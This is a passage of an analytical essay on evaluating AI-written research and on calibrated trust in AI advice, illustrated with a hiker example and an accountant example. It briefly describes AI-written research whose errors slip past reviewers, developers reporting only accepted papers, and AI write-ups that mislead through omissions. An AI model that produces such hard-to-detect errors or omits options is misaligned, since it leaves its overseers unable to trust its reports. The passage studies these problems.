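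Ordinary peer review gives noisy feedback too. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. If each of 20 poor papers has a 10% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one is accepted is 88%.

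Research on whether an AI system is safe is harder still to learn from. In most fields, later results expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, can't rely on this, because a mistake might be discovered only after a dangerous system is in use. They also expect the errors in AI-written research to be those reviewers are least likely to notice, because training on human approval removes the more noticeable ones first.

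Sound studies can support an overconfident conclusion. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption about how AI systems behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5%. Checking each study separately would not reveal which case applies. In his 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Joe Carlsmith considers conceptual work especially difficult to evaluate, because neither experiments nor formal proof can settle it.

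### Does calibrated trust need a correct answer?

The idea of calibrated trust assumes that an AI's answers can be right or wrong. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers now apply the idea to many decisions that have no right or wrong answer. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter. The AI is right about the distance, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head.

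The hiker was right to trust the AI, but doing so did her little good. Benk and Sokol trace the problem to three assumptions behind trust calibration. The first is that there is a correct answer to compare with the AI's. The second is that the standard for judging the AI stays the same, although talking to an AI can change what a person wants. The third is that the decision has a fixed frame, meaning that the goals, options and possible consequences are already known. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience, and shelter may have mattered more to her than speed. A study that recorded only whether she followed good advice would leave out these other options and priorities.

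The first objection is weaker than the example suggests. Nobody can predict whether a particular hiker will fall, but records of thousands of hikers could show how often people get hurt on each path in the rain. An AI could forecast that risk, and people could score its forecasts as they score a weather forecaster's. Part of the hiker's trouble was that the AI answered a question about distance when she needed to know how dangerous each path was.

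The second objection is harder to meet. Suppose the client with the family business wants a steady income, but after a month of talking to an AI she decides she cares more about growth. If she later says the advice was excellent, she may be judging it by a goal the AI gave her. Writing down her goals before the first conversation would at least show her that they had changed, but not whether the change was a mistake.

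One reply to the fixed-frame objection is that open-ended work has parts that people can check. The accountant can check what the law allows and how much tax the client would owe if she gave the business away now or in five years. If a crucial part is wrong, the accountant has good reason to doubt the whole recommendation. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and many parts of a large decision are well defined.

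But a plan can pass every such check and still be bad. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all its engineering, but experts rejected the two papers it produced. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups they examined were misleading mainly because of omissions. The accountant might verify 20 of the AI's statements about the client's options and find them all true, even if the AI never mentioned that the client could sell the business to its employees. She would have learned to trust its statements about the options it listed, but she could not tell from them that one was missing.

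She can get some evidence about missing options by listing her own before she reads the AI's. Suppose she thinks of six, the AI lists eight, and four appear on both lists. The AI found four of her six, or two-thirds. If its eight options are also two-thirds of all the sensible ones, there are about 12 in total. The two lists together contain ten, so about two are missing from both. This estimate assumes that she and the AI think of options independently. In practice, both will tend to list the obvious ones, so they have probably missed more than two.
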